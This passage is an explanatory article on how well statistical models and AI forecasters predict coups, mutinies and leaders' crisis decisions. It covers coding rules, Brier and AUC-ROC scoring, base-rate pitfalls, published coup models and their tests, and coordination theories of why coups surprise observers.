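# How far machines can forecast coups, mutinies and leaders' decisions in political crises

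## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Political crisis forecasting means estimating the probability of a coup, an army revolt or another sudden break in a country's government. Political scientists began studying the conditions behind coups in the 1960s, and since the early 2010s some have published yearly risk estimates for most of the world's countries. They use statistical models to find conditions that tend to precede coups. Researchers now also use language models for this task. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually connected to a search engine and other software, that estimates the probability of future events.

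Governments want such estimates because they have little time once a crisis starts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a playbook for American officials, Cecily Brewer counts more than 490 successful and failed coups since 1950 and warns that such crises often come suddenly. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) presents worldwide forecasts made for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research programme.

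### Where, when and who

People who ask whether a machine can predict a coup may want to know which countries are at risk this year, when an event will happen, or what one named person will decide.

Most published forecasts are about countries. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave each of 161 countries a probability of a coup attempt during the year. They used slow-moving public facts, such as the leader's time in office, the type of government, economic growth and infant mortality. A probability based on facts like these is a country's structural risk. Burundi had the highest, at 12%, which still meant that an attempt there was unlikely. Ten countries at 10% each should have one attempt between them on average, but these probabilities can't be used to tell which of the ten it will be.

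When a leader will be removed is harder to forecast than where, because the facts that distinguish Burundi from Canada, such as wealth, change little from one month to the next. Beger and colleagues therefore use two equations. The first estimates whether a country's leader is at risk of irregular removal at all, mostly from these slow-changing variables. The second estimates how soon the removal will come, mostly from variables that change month by month, such as protests and threats between dissidents and the government.

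A forecast can also target a single decision by one leader. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, apparently without the prior support of leaders in his own party. This looks like an idiosyncratic decision, meaning one that depends so heavily on a leader's beliefs, temper or private calculation that another person in the same post might have chosen differently. Ward and Beger concede that they have no metric for "the idiosyncrasies that happen behind the White House or Kremlin walls". Some researchers try to forecast such decisions by leader simulation, in which a person or a language model plays the leader.

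Skill at one of these tasks is poor evidence of skill at another. A model could rank all 161 countries perfectly for the year and still be no use to an embassy deciding whether to evacuate its staff the next day.

### What counts as a coup

Ward and Beger use the coding rule from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which defines a coup attempt as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt counts even if it fails or nobody is killed. The target has to be the chief executive, so Powell and Thyne exclude the Argentine officers who forced a cabinet to resign in 1959 while President Frondizi stayed in office. The perpetrators have to come from inside the state, which rules out rebels, crowds and foreign armies. Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 therefore doesn't count. An attempt with foreign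 help can still count, as Iran in 1953 does, because Iranians carried out the overthrow.

The rule covers only overt attempts, so Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because large news outlets often miss them and partly because governments have reasons to invent them. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 therefore failed, because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to guessing what the plotters wanted.

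These choices change the data a model learns from. Powell and Thyne pooled 14 earlier datasets and merged the duplicates they could date, which left 1,259 alleged coups to check. Only about 450 met their definition. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases. Another 167 involved no open attempt to seize control, and 153 were insurgent fighting. Their final list had 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, almost exactly half of them successful.

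A mutiny is collective disobedience by soldiers or armed units, whether or not they aim to take power. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022), in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, define it slightly more narrowly as a revolt by active-duty troops for goals other than political power, at least at the outset. They found 159 cases, nine of them marked as lower-confidence, partly because soldiers' motives can remain unclear. In Madagascar in 2012, for example, soldiers began shooting at a military base and gave no reason. Some mutinies turn into coups, as in Mali in 2012, when a small revolt in a barracks ended with the mutineers removing the government.

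Forecasters who care more about a leader's fall than about who caused it use a broader category, irregular leadership change, which is a leader's loss of power outside the state's laws and conventions, by coup, revolt or otherwise. The standard source is Archigos, a dataset of political leaders that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza describe in *Introducing Archigos*. It has separate codes for removal by protesters, rebels, soldiers, foreign forces and lone assassins. The category overlaps only partly with coups. Beger and colleagues counted 40 irregular exits between March 2001 and December 2013, against 16 coups. Their list includes the Romanian prime minister Emil Boc, who resigned under protest pressure in 2012. Failed coups are excluded because they leave the leader in place.

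In a self-coup, a sitting leader acts illegally against parliament, the courts or other parts of the regime to stay in power longer or rule more freely. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times shortly after Yoon's declaration, classed it as a failed self-coup. They contrasted it with Bolivia in 2017, where the courts approved an extension of President Evo Morales's term limits, which harmed democracy but was not a coup. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and found that existing datasets disagree considerably about them. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so under their rule the correct answer to "Was there a coup attempt in South Korea in December 2024?" is no, although soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly.

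A mutiny can be hard to tell from a coup attempt, as events in Niger show. On the night of 28 August 2026 soldiers took hostages at the air base in the capital, Niamey, and fought troops loyal to the junta until late the next day. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) called it a mutiny, as the government did. But in *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (Cascais and Barry, 2026), the governance expert Pape Ibrahima Kane called it an attempted coup. The targets support Kane's view. According to the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026), the airport, the presidential palace and the state broadcaster are the usual trio in the region's coups. But the soldiers issued no communiqué, and nobody outside their ranks can be sure what they wanted. Powell and Thyne "tentatively" entered the episode in their running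 dataset as a coup attempt.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 12%, so scoring has to cover many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Disputes over how to code an event also affect the score. Suppose someone had put the chance of a coup attempt in Niger in August 2026 at 15%. That forecast scores 0.72 if the tentative coding as a coup attempt stands and 0.02 if the coders settle on mutiny.

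Brier scores for rare events can look good even when the forecaster has no skill. Suppose five of 161 countries have one coup attempt each in a year. A forecaster who gives every country zero risk scores 5/161, or 0.031, far better than the 0.25 earned by giving every country 50%. Someone who knows only the base rate, meaning how often this kind of event happens in a given period, can give every country 3.1% and score 0.030. A Brier score for coups therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of simple forecasts like these on the same questions.

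A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the cases given a 10% probability should come true. Calibration is valuable but not sufficient. The forecaster who gave 3.1% to all 161 countries was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts did not distinguish higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones.

Researchers measure how well a model separates event cases from non-event cases with the AUC-ROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen event case a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-event case. Suppose a model gave risks of 12% and 4% to two countries that had coups, and 8%, 3% and 1% to three that did not. There are six ways to pair a coup country with a quiet one, and the coup country has the higher risk in five of them, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The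 score depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing all five by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. Beger and Ward also report the area under a precision-recall curve on Predictive Heuristics, the site for their later forecasts. On that measure, random guessing scores the base rate, which was 0.012 for coup attempts in their test years, 2010 to 2019.

Officials often need a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which a probability counts as an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that were right. Recall is the share of events that had an alarm. If a model raises ten alarms in a period with four coup attempts, and two of the alarms are right, its precision is 20% and its recall is 50%. A lower threshold usually catches more events but produces more false alarms.

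### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 161 countries have a total of five coup attempts a year, roughly what Ward and Beger expected for 2017. That is five attempts in 161 × 12 = 1,932 country-months, or a monthly base rate of about 0.26%. Suppose also that a model catches 80% of attempts and wrongly flags 10% of the country-months without an attempt.

In a year it catches four of the five attempts. It also flags a tenth of the 1,927 quiet country-months, which is about 193 false alarms. That makes 197 alarms, or about 16 a month, and four of the 197 are right: a precision of 2%. Bayes' rule, which turns a base rate and a model's error rates into the chance that an alarm is right, gives the same answer:

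0.8 × 0.0026 / (0.8 × 0.0026 + 0.1 × 0.9974) ≈ 0.02

The alarms are still informative. A flagged country has about eight times the average monthly risk, and an unflagged one has less than a quarter of it. But the alarms don't justify acting as though a coup were coming. For half of them to be right at the same recall, the model could raise only four false alarms a year, or about one for every 480 quiet country-months.

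Five attempts a year may also be too many. Ward and Beger thought their figure was probably high, since the years after 2001 averaged two to four attempts. With three, precision falls to about 1.2%.

The length of the forecast window matters even more. Here is the same model, with the same 80% and 10%, on windows of a year, a month and a day:

| Window | Base rate per country | Alarms per year | Share of alarms that are right |
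|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1% | about 20 | 20% |
| Month | 0.26% | about 197 | 2% |
| Day | 0.009% | about 5,900 | 0.07% |

The model is as good in the bottom row as in the top one, but the question is harder because the same five events are among 58,765 country-days. In practice, error rates would vary with the forecast window, but a daily forecast would still need far fewer false alarms per quiet case to match the yearly one.

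This arithmetic also shows why 99% accuracy doesn't make a model good. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. The model above gets about 90% of country-months right. Always predicting "no coup" gets 1,927 of 1,932 right, or 99.7%, but misses every coup. The same problem appears in real data from Beger and colleagues, where 44 of 25,748 country-months had an irregular leadership change. At one threshold, their model flagged 2,221 months, 22 of which had such a change. They report an accuracy of 98.8%, but their counts give 91.4%. Predicting no change in every month would have been 99.8% accurate.

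Scoring month by month is a little unfair to such models, because an alarm in May for a coup in June counts as a false alarm in May and a miss in June. When Beger and colleagues gave credit for alarms within six months of an event, precision at that threshold rose from 1% to about 4%.

### Three sources of a miss

Sometimes the facts were public and the model handled them badly. Niger had many public warning signs before its failed coup. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recalls in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that soldiers at the Termit garrison mutinied in 2025 over living conditions and supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Later that year a junior officer confronted a leading member of the junta over the conduct of the war. A model that uses only income and regime type cannot take account of such reports,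 though a better one might. But the reports look more predictive in hindsight than they were. Ben Hammou sees similar pressures in Burkina Faso and Mali, so the grievances could have raised the estimate for Niger without showing that a coup attempt would come on the last weekend of August.

In other cases only insiders knew of the plan. In 1992 soldiers in Sierra Leone left the front line and set out for the capital, Freetown, and the government fell. Schiel and colleagues recount interviews in which enlisted men later insisted that they had gone to mutiny and had no intention of seizing power. The officers described the mutiny as a ruse to bring the enlisted men along. Because the officers had kept their plan from many of their own troops, better statistics on public data would not have exposed it, though an informant among the officers might have.

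Sometimes soldiers have not yet decided to stage a coup when they first protest. On 23 December 1999, about 50 soldiers in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, protested over unpaid bonuses from a peacekeeping mission. Negotiations failed, and the protest became a coup against President Henri Konan Bédié. If the first demands were sincere, a spy in the barracks the day before would have found angry men but no plan for a coup. The Egmont Institute raises the possibility that soldiers in Niger also changed their aims during the fighting.

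Freetown and Abidjan looked similar from outside, since in both cases a new government followed unrest among soldiers in the country's largest city. But an intelligence service could in principle have removed the uncertainty in Freetown days ahead, while in Abidjan it could at most have estimated what the soldiers would do if the talks broke down. This difference matters for irreducible error, the error that a perfect forecaster would still make with a given body of information. More information reduces that error, but information gathered before a decision is made cannot include the decision itself.

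## How well do statistical models forecast coups and mutinies?

Published coup models rank a country that will have a coup attempt as riskier than one that won't about four times in five. But most of their alarms are false, and most of the evidence for the models comes from tests that researchers ran after the events. None of the models described below forecasts mutinies.

### How researchers build a coup model

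Beger and colleagues, who worked at Duke University, describe each step of their model of irregular leadership change. They begin with a table with one row per country per month, covering up to 168 countries over 157 months. The outcome column is 1 if the country had an irregular leadership change that month and 0 if it didn't. They list 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, 44 of which appear in their scored data.

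The other columns hold about 200 possible predictors. They include monthly counts of protests and threats that software extracts from news reports, measures of unrest in neighbouring or politically similar countries, and slow-changing facts such as GDP per head. The news-based predictors come from the month before the outcome, because a forecaster in February can't know about protests in March.

That rule is easy to break by accident. Coups sometimes lead to elections, so a column counting the time to the next election would give a model information about elections that took place only because of a coup. Beger and Ward left elections out of their yearly coup model partly for this reason, as they explain in Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*.

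Next, the Duke researchers divide the table by date. They use the months up to the end of 2009 to fit seven models, each on one theme, such as protest, public finances or unrest spreading from abroad. They then check these models against the months from January 2010 to April 2012 and weight each by how well it did and how much it added to the others. The model of unrest spreading from abroad gets 68% of the weight, the one on internal conflict gets 29%, and the other five share the rest. The researchers keep the last 23 months, from May 2012, to test the combined model.

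To forecast several months ahead, they combine the monthly risks. If p₁ to p₆ are the risks in each of the next six months, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆)

so a steady risk of 1% a month becomes 5.9% over half a year.

Beger and Ward built the yearly coup model on the same plan but with different methods. They trained it on data from 1960 to 2006 and tested it on 2007 to 2016. They used a lasso regression, which starts with many predictors and shrinks the weight of the weak ones to zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each use a random part of the data. With either method, the researcher doesn't have to choose a short list of causes in advance. Beger and Ward estimated the risks of successful and failed coups separately, then combined them. For Turkey in 2017, the estimated risks were 4% and 6%, so the combined risk of any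 attempt was 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or about 10%.

A model can only learn from country-years with reasonably complete data. Predictive Heuristics reports that about 30% of the coup attempts since 1960 dropped out of the data, mostly because the World Bank had no GDP figures for them. Many of the missing country-years are from newly independent former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where a military coup was especially likely. Beger and Ward also left out the size, budget and structure of armed forces because the records have too many gaps, so their coup model contains almost no information about the people who carry out coups.

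### The instability model of 2010

The oldest of the main projects forecasts a broader range of events than coups. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues set out to forecast civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes" two years ahead. They did this for the same CIA-funded task force that later paid for the Duke work. An adverse regime change is a collapse of central authority, a takeover by a radical revolutionary regime or a large shift from democracy towards authoritarian rule. A coup against an elected government can therefore count, but the replacement of one general by another usually doesn't.

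The researchers identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, and had usable data from two years earlier for 117 of them. They matched each of these with three stable countries from the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that had no instability from 1965 to 1971. Their final model used only four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were at the greatest risk. The model classified over 80% of cases correctly.

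That figure applies to a matched sample in which one case in four was about to become unstable. In the full data the share was 1.9%. If the model missed 20% of onsets and wrongly flagged 20% of stable cases, 57% of its alarms would be right in the matched sample, but only about 7% in the full data. The real task is probably harder still, because the stable countries in the sample had to remain calm for four years after the date of their data. Excluding countries that soon ran into trouble makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which countries to exclude.

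The model's accuracy also depended on the period. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested it again on different years and found that it predicted best in 1995 to 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their own out-of-sample check. It did relatively poorly in later years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and they conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, even a properly conducted test on later years may be a poor guide to how well a model will predict in the decade after that.

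Nobody can now run the 2010 model in its original form, because its measure of state-led discrimination has not been updated since 2009, as Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. Their replacement uses regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. For forecasts one year ahead, its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.108, about five times what guessing would score given the base rate of 2.0%. Averaged over different thresholds, only about one alarm in nine was right.

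### The Duke forecasts

On the test months from May 2012 to March 2014, the Duke model had an AUC-ROC of 0.839. Beger and colleagues also report a recall of 25% and a precision of 7.4%. With eight leadership changes in the period, these figures imply 27 alarms, two of them correct. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that best balanced precision and recall in those same test months, which a forecaster in 2012 could not have done.

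The scores were much better when the researchers combined the monthly risks into yearly ones. The AUC-ROC rose to 0.959, and four of nine alarms were right. Part of the gain comes from the longer window, which makes the question easier. But nobody could have issued these yearly forecasts in January, because they use data from later months. Ukraine's risk for 2014 includes its risk for February, which already reflects January's reports of protest. President Viktor Yanukovych fled in late February. The model's monthly risk for Ukraine had risen tenfold since November, so it did respond to the crisis, but the researchers only calculated this afterwards.

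The researchers also argue that many false alarms were near misses. With a strict threshold, the model raised 81 alarms over the whole period from 2001 to 2014. Four were right, and the model missed 40 of the 44 leadership changes. If an alarm within six months of an event counts as correct, the share of correct alarms rises to 52%. This is the most encouraging figure in the paper, but it includes the years the researchers trained the model on, and by their description an alarm could count even if it came after the event.

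The project produced one real forecast, a list delivered on 8 May 2014 of the 20 countries most at risk between April and September. Ukraine was first at 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19%, Yemen at 10%, Egypt at 7% and Thailand at 6%. The 20 probabilities add up to about 1.2, which implies one or two leadership changes among the 20 countries.

Thailand's army seized power on 22 May, two weeks after the sponsor received the list. Thailand was ranked fifth out of more than 160 countries, which is a good result, but it was already in an open crisis. Its constitutional court had removed the prime minister the day before the sponsor received the list. Ukraine, ranked first, filled its presidency through the election already scheduled for 25 May. The public could not see the forecast in time. The paper appeared online on 24 September, six days before the forecast period ended. Its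 text mentions fighting in Libya in July, so the researchers had edited the commentary after sending the list to the sponsor.

### Yearly coup forecasts and Turkey in 2016

Beger and Ward's yearly forecasts are easier to judge, because they published them at the start of the year and used a strict definition of a coup attempt. In tests on 2007 to 2016, Predictive Heuristics reports an AUC-ROC of 0.806 and a precision-recall area of 0.052, and says that most positive predictions were false alarms. The edition for 2020 used only random forests and added newer data on leaders, ethnic groups and democracy. In tests on 2010 to 2019, Predictive Heuristics reports an AUC-ROC of 0.810 and a precision-recall area of 0.047, about four times the base rate of 0.012. This means that about 95% of the alarms were false when averaged over different thresholds.

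These forecasts mostly reflect structural risk, which sometimes produces odd results. The model gave the United States a 2% chance of a coup attempt in 2017, ranking it 103rd of 161 countries by risk and above almost all other developed democracies, because its infant mortality is higher than in most rich countries. Infant mortality is a useful sign of weak government across the whole world, but it is probably a poor measure of American generals' loyalty.

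On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Six months later, Ward and Beger tested whether their model would have forecast the attempt, using data from before 2016 to rank countries by risk for that year. Turkey ranked 11th for a failed coup attempt and 26th for any coup attempt. Its estimated risk had risen sharply since 2015, when it did not stand out in their ranking or in the forecasts published by the political scientist Jay Ulfelder.

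The test, which Ward and Beger present under the heading "We tested our model retrospectively — and it worked", had limited success. It placed Turkey in the top sixth of the list, when most people had not expected a coup there. But Turkey's was the only coup attempt in the world in 2016, so raising an alarm for every country down to 26th place would have meant 25 false alarms. The ranking also came out in January 2017, after the attempt, so it was not a real forecast. A forecaster in January 2016 would have had to guess some of the latest figures, as Beger and Ward did for their 2017 forecast. The test therefore suggests only that a model like this could have put Turkey on a watch list.

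The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 were published before the outcomes were known. However, the accuracy scores published with them are for earlier years, which the modelers already knew about when they designed the models. Beger and Ward acknowledge this problem, warning that repeatedly using a test period to guide decisions can make a model look better than it is. They wrote in early 2017 that their forecasts would be easy to check at the end of the year.

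### CoupCast, the IMF and the African coups since 2020

CoupCast, the most ambitious attempt at continuous forecasting, used machine learning to estimate the risk of a coup in every country each month. Curtis Bell started it at One Earth Future, an American foundation. It moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, co-author of the standard coup dataset, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. Its public archive stops at August 2021. The project's page announces a relaunch for spring 2025 but has no newer estimates or accuracy scores, so it is unclear whether the relaunch took place.

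One of CoupCast's apparent successes shows how hard it is to check claims that a model forecast a coup. In May 2022 Mali's military government announced that soldiers had attempted a coup on the night of 11 May. The following month Reyna and Ben Hammou (2022), in *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*, wrote that CoupCast's estimates for May showed a significant coup risk there. Their summary gave no probability or rank, and they pointed to the estimates only after the announcement. They noted that observers doubted whether an attempt had happened, since nobody had seen troops moving that night. Mali had also had two successful coups since 2020, so almost any model would have rated its coup risk as high.

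The International Monetary Fund published the largest test on the recent African coups. In *Political Fragility*, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 55 predictors from 1970 to 2019 and used it to estimate the yearly risk of a coup attempt in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The AUC-ROC was 0.878. Of the ten countries that had coups or attempts in the period they examined, nine, all in sub-Saharan Africa, were among the 25 with the highest average risk. The model missed the tenth, Myanmar, where the army took power in February 2021.

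This is a good result, but there are at least two reasons to discount it. First, the paper came out in February 2024, after all of these coups. Second, the list of 25 ranks countries by their average risk over the three years, and recent coups are among the model's strongest predictors. Mali's coup in August 2020 would therefore have raised its estimated risk for 2021 and 2022, and moved it up the list that was then compared with Mali's coups. This problem affects the "nine out of ten" figure but may not affect the AUC-ROC.

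The third reason is that a very crude rule would have found the same nine countries. All but one of the coups and attempts in 2020 to 2023 were in sub-Saharan Africa, so flagging the whole region would also have missed only Myanmar. That rule would have flagged nearly 50 countries, while the model flagged 25. Halving the list is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than the headline figure suggests. Cebotari and colleagues did not name the flagged countries that had no coup, citing "understandable sensitivities", but their figures show that there were 16, even with a window of about three years.

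Cebotari and colleagues say that their model mainly picks up differences between countries and is worse at detecting temporary pressures. For Niger, which had a coup in July 2023, its estimates pointed to conflict, weak growth, a young population and coups in neighbouring countries. For Gabon, where soldiers took over a month later, they pointed to inequality and weak democracy. These are plausible reasons to worry about both countries, but they had been present for years. The immediate cause in Niger was reportedly the president's plan to dismiss the head of his guard. Cebotari and colleagues call such triggers "quite random and unpredictable".

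### Comparing the scores

| Model | Outcome and window | Test years | AUC-ROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Irregular leadership change, month | 2012–14 | 0.839 | 2 of 27 alarms right |
| Beger and colleagues, months combined | Irregular leadership change, year | 2012–14 | 0.959 | 4 of 9 alarms right |
| Predictive Heuristics, 2017 edition | Coup attempt, year | 2007–16 | 0.806 | Precision-recall area 0.052 |
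| Predictive Heuristics, 2020 edition | Coup attempt, year | 2010–19 | 0.810 | Precision-recall area 0.047 |
| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempt, year | 2020–22 | 0.878 | 9 of the top 25 countries had a coup or attempt by September 2023 |

This table is not a reliable ranking of the models, because they forecast different events over different windows and were all tested on very few events. The 2020 edition of the yearly forecasts was tested on 18 cases in ten years. With that few cases, the standard error of an AUC-ROC of 0.81 is about 0.06, so the model's true skill could plausibly lie between 0.69 and 0.93. For the Duke model, with eight events, the standard error is about 0.09. One or two coups in unexpected places would be enough to reorder the table. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that these models rank countries much better than chance.

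The tests are also getting old. The latest covers 2020 to 2022, or up to September 2023 if one includes the IMF's list of 25. None covers the coup in Madagascar in 2025 or the fighting in Niger in August 2026. Their age matters because the frequency of coups has changed so much. According to Cebotari and colleagues, there were about 12 coups and attempts a year in the 1960s, three a year from 2010 to 2019, and 15 in total between 2020 and September 2023. A model trained on one period may give probabilities that are far too high or too low in the next, as Ward and Beger suspected of theirs.

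### Which causes of coups hold up

A model can forecast fairly well without showing why coups happen, and researchers have proposed about a hundred causes. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, organise them around the choice that plotters face. Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds, B what the plotters gain if it does and C what they get if it fails, which is normally a heavy loss. They should act if

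pB + (1 − p)C

is better for them than leaving things as they are. Slow growth might raise p, because fewer people would defend the government. Control over oil revenue might raise B. Harsh punishment makes C worse.

A proposed cause of coups can look important in one regression but not in another, depending on which other variables the researcher includes. Gassebner and colleagues found that even the most popular variable, income per head, appeared in fewer than 80% of 42 earlier studies. They therefore tested 66 proposed causes in an extreme bounds analysis, which checks whether a result holds when the other variables change. They used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Seven common variables, including income, growth, democracy and coup history, stayed in every regression. To test each of the remaining 59, they added it to these seven together with every possible combination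 of up to three others, which took over three million regressions. A cause passed if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

Only eight of the 59 passed, and only one did at a stricter threshold of 95%. Among the seven common variables, slow growth, a history of coups and the time since the last coup held up. The other robust signs of higher risk included government crises, purges, strikes and repression. Secure property rights, democratic neighbours and faster population growth went with lower risk, though the authors had not expected the population result and could not explain it. Most of these results remained when they compared each country only with itself at other times, and civil war also proved robust.

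Income and democracy did not pass the strict test, and neither did any feature of the armed forces, including coup-proofing, the measures that rulers take to make a coup harder to organise, such as splitting the army into rival units. The authors conclude that income and democracy "do not affect" vulnerability to coups, which is a stronger claim than their method allows. As they acknowledge, failing the test doesn't prove that a variable is irrelevant. Coup-proofing, for example, could work well and still appear most often where the risk of a coup is high, because rulers are likely to split up their armies when they already fear a coup.

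The finding on income also conflicts less with the IMF's than it first appears to. Cebotari and colleagues list poverty among the sources of fragility, but in their model it acts largely by making other problems worse. A fall in growth, for example, raises coup risk much more in a poor country than in a rich one. Gassebner and colleagues entered each variable separately, so they did not look for such combinations.

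Researchers disagree more sharply about whether coups spread across borders. The Duke model gave most of its weight to unrest in neighbouring countries, and in the IMF model the coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Chad were a major reason for Niger's high risk. But Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Miller and others that found that coups don't spread, although protests and strikes seem to. Neighbours in the Sahel share an insurgency, poverty and weak governments, so a cluster of coups there doesn't prove that one caused the next.

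The dispute matters less for forecasting than for policy, because a coup in a neighboring country can be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause another. Beger and colleagues also warn that statistical significance is a poor guide to predictive power. Gassebner and colleagues explained past coups and did not try to predict later ones, so their list shows which variables are worth including in a model, but not how accurate the model would be.

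### Mutinies

Researchers have studied mutinies much less than coups, and the models above treat most of them as non-events. If soldiers seize a barracks over unpaid wages and go home once they are paid, that month is coded 0 because the mutiny was neither a coup attempt nor an irregular leadership change. A warning for that country would count as a false alarm, even if it reflected real unrest in the army.

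The data include only the mutinies that went furthest. Mali's March 2012 mutiny, for example, appears because it ended with the president's removal. A model trained on such data can learn only about the small share of mutinies that became coups and cannot compare them with those that didn't.

Schiel, Powell and Faulkner have compiled data on mutinies in Africa, and Maggie Dwyer and Jaclyn Johnson have compiled other mutiny records. A shortage of events is not the main obstacle to forecasting mutinies, since the Duke team built its model on only 45 events. The 159 African mutinies from 1950 to 2018 average about 2.3 a year, or nearly 5% per country per year, which is a higher base rate than most coup models work with.

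Good predictors are harder to find. Accounts of individual mutinies often mention late pay, poor supplies, dangerous postings and anger at senior officers, as in Abidjan in 1999 and at Niger's Termit garrison in 2025. But these accounts cover only mutinies that happened. To find out how well late pay predicts a mutiny, a researcher would also need to know about garrisons where pay was late and the soldiers did not mutiny. Armies rarely publish that information, and Beger and Ward could not even find complete figures on the size and budgets of armed forces. Infighting within the military, which they wanted to include, is even harder to measure.

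The findings about coups can't safely be applied to mutinies. Slow growth and past coups may raise the risk of mutiny too, but a mutiny over pay has different aims from a coup and needs far fewer supporters. It can also start in a single unit, and because all of these models cover whole countries, even a perfect estimate would not identify which garrison will mutiny.

None of the projects described here has tested forecasts of mutinies, and there seems to be no well-known test by anyone else. For now, the best starting point is probably the base rate of mutinies in a country or region, adjusted for recent unrest in the army, though nobody has shown how accurate such an estimate would be.

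## Why do coups, mutinies and attacks surprise people who know the risk?

Better data would improve coup models, but people with far better data than any model have been surprised too. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, collected examples from the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia, but the Tsar fell that winter. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive it.

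Theorists have offered three main explanations. People in a crisis act on guesses about what others will do, they have reasons to hide what they know and want, and they react to warnings, including forecasts.

### What officers expect of each other

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup attempt as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers who back the losing side risk prison or execution, so they may join plotters they despise if the plot looks certain to succeed, or stay in barracks if they sympathise with the plotters but think they look weak.

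On this view, plotters need to persuade the rest of the army that they have already won. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that they often seize the main radio station because a broadcast can convince every garrison at once that almost the whole military supports the coup. Singh calls this "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, it amounts to bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has defected.

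If Singh is right, public opinion is a poor guide to coups. Good Authority's reviewer once judged a coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed an overwhelming majority there rejected military rule. After an exchange with Singh, the reviewer conceded that this was a mistake.

The evidence for Singh's theory is mixed. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and Singh takes the poor record of junior plotters as support for his view. But generals also command more troops, so the same pattern would appear if coups were simply battles. Junior officers sometimes win, too, as they did in Turkey in 1960, although attempts there outside the chain of command failed in 1962, 1963 and 2016. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects to Singh's use of a failed coup in Ghana in 1967. The plotters controlled the messaging and confused the senior officers, which should bring success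 under the theory, but loyal mid-level officers then arrested them.

Singh mainly explains who wins once an attempt has begun. His account also bears on timing, because plotters who understand the game will wait until they expect others to follow. That expectation can change in a day, while growth, regime type and infant mortality stay the same.

### One officer's threshold

A process like this can depend on a single person. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Its example is a crowd that might riot, but the same arithmetic applies equally to officers.

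Suppose 100 officers are considering a revolt. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must revolt before that officer joins. The officer with a threshold of 0 acts first, the second joins the first, the third joins those two, and eventually all 100 revolt. If the officer with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, only the first officer would revolt, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to act.

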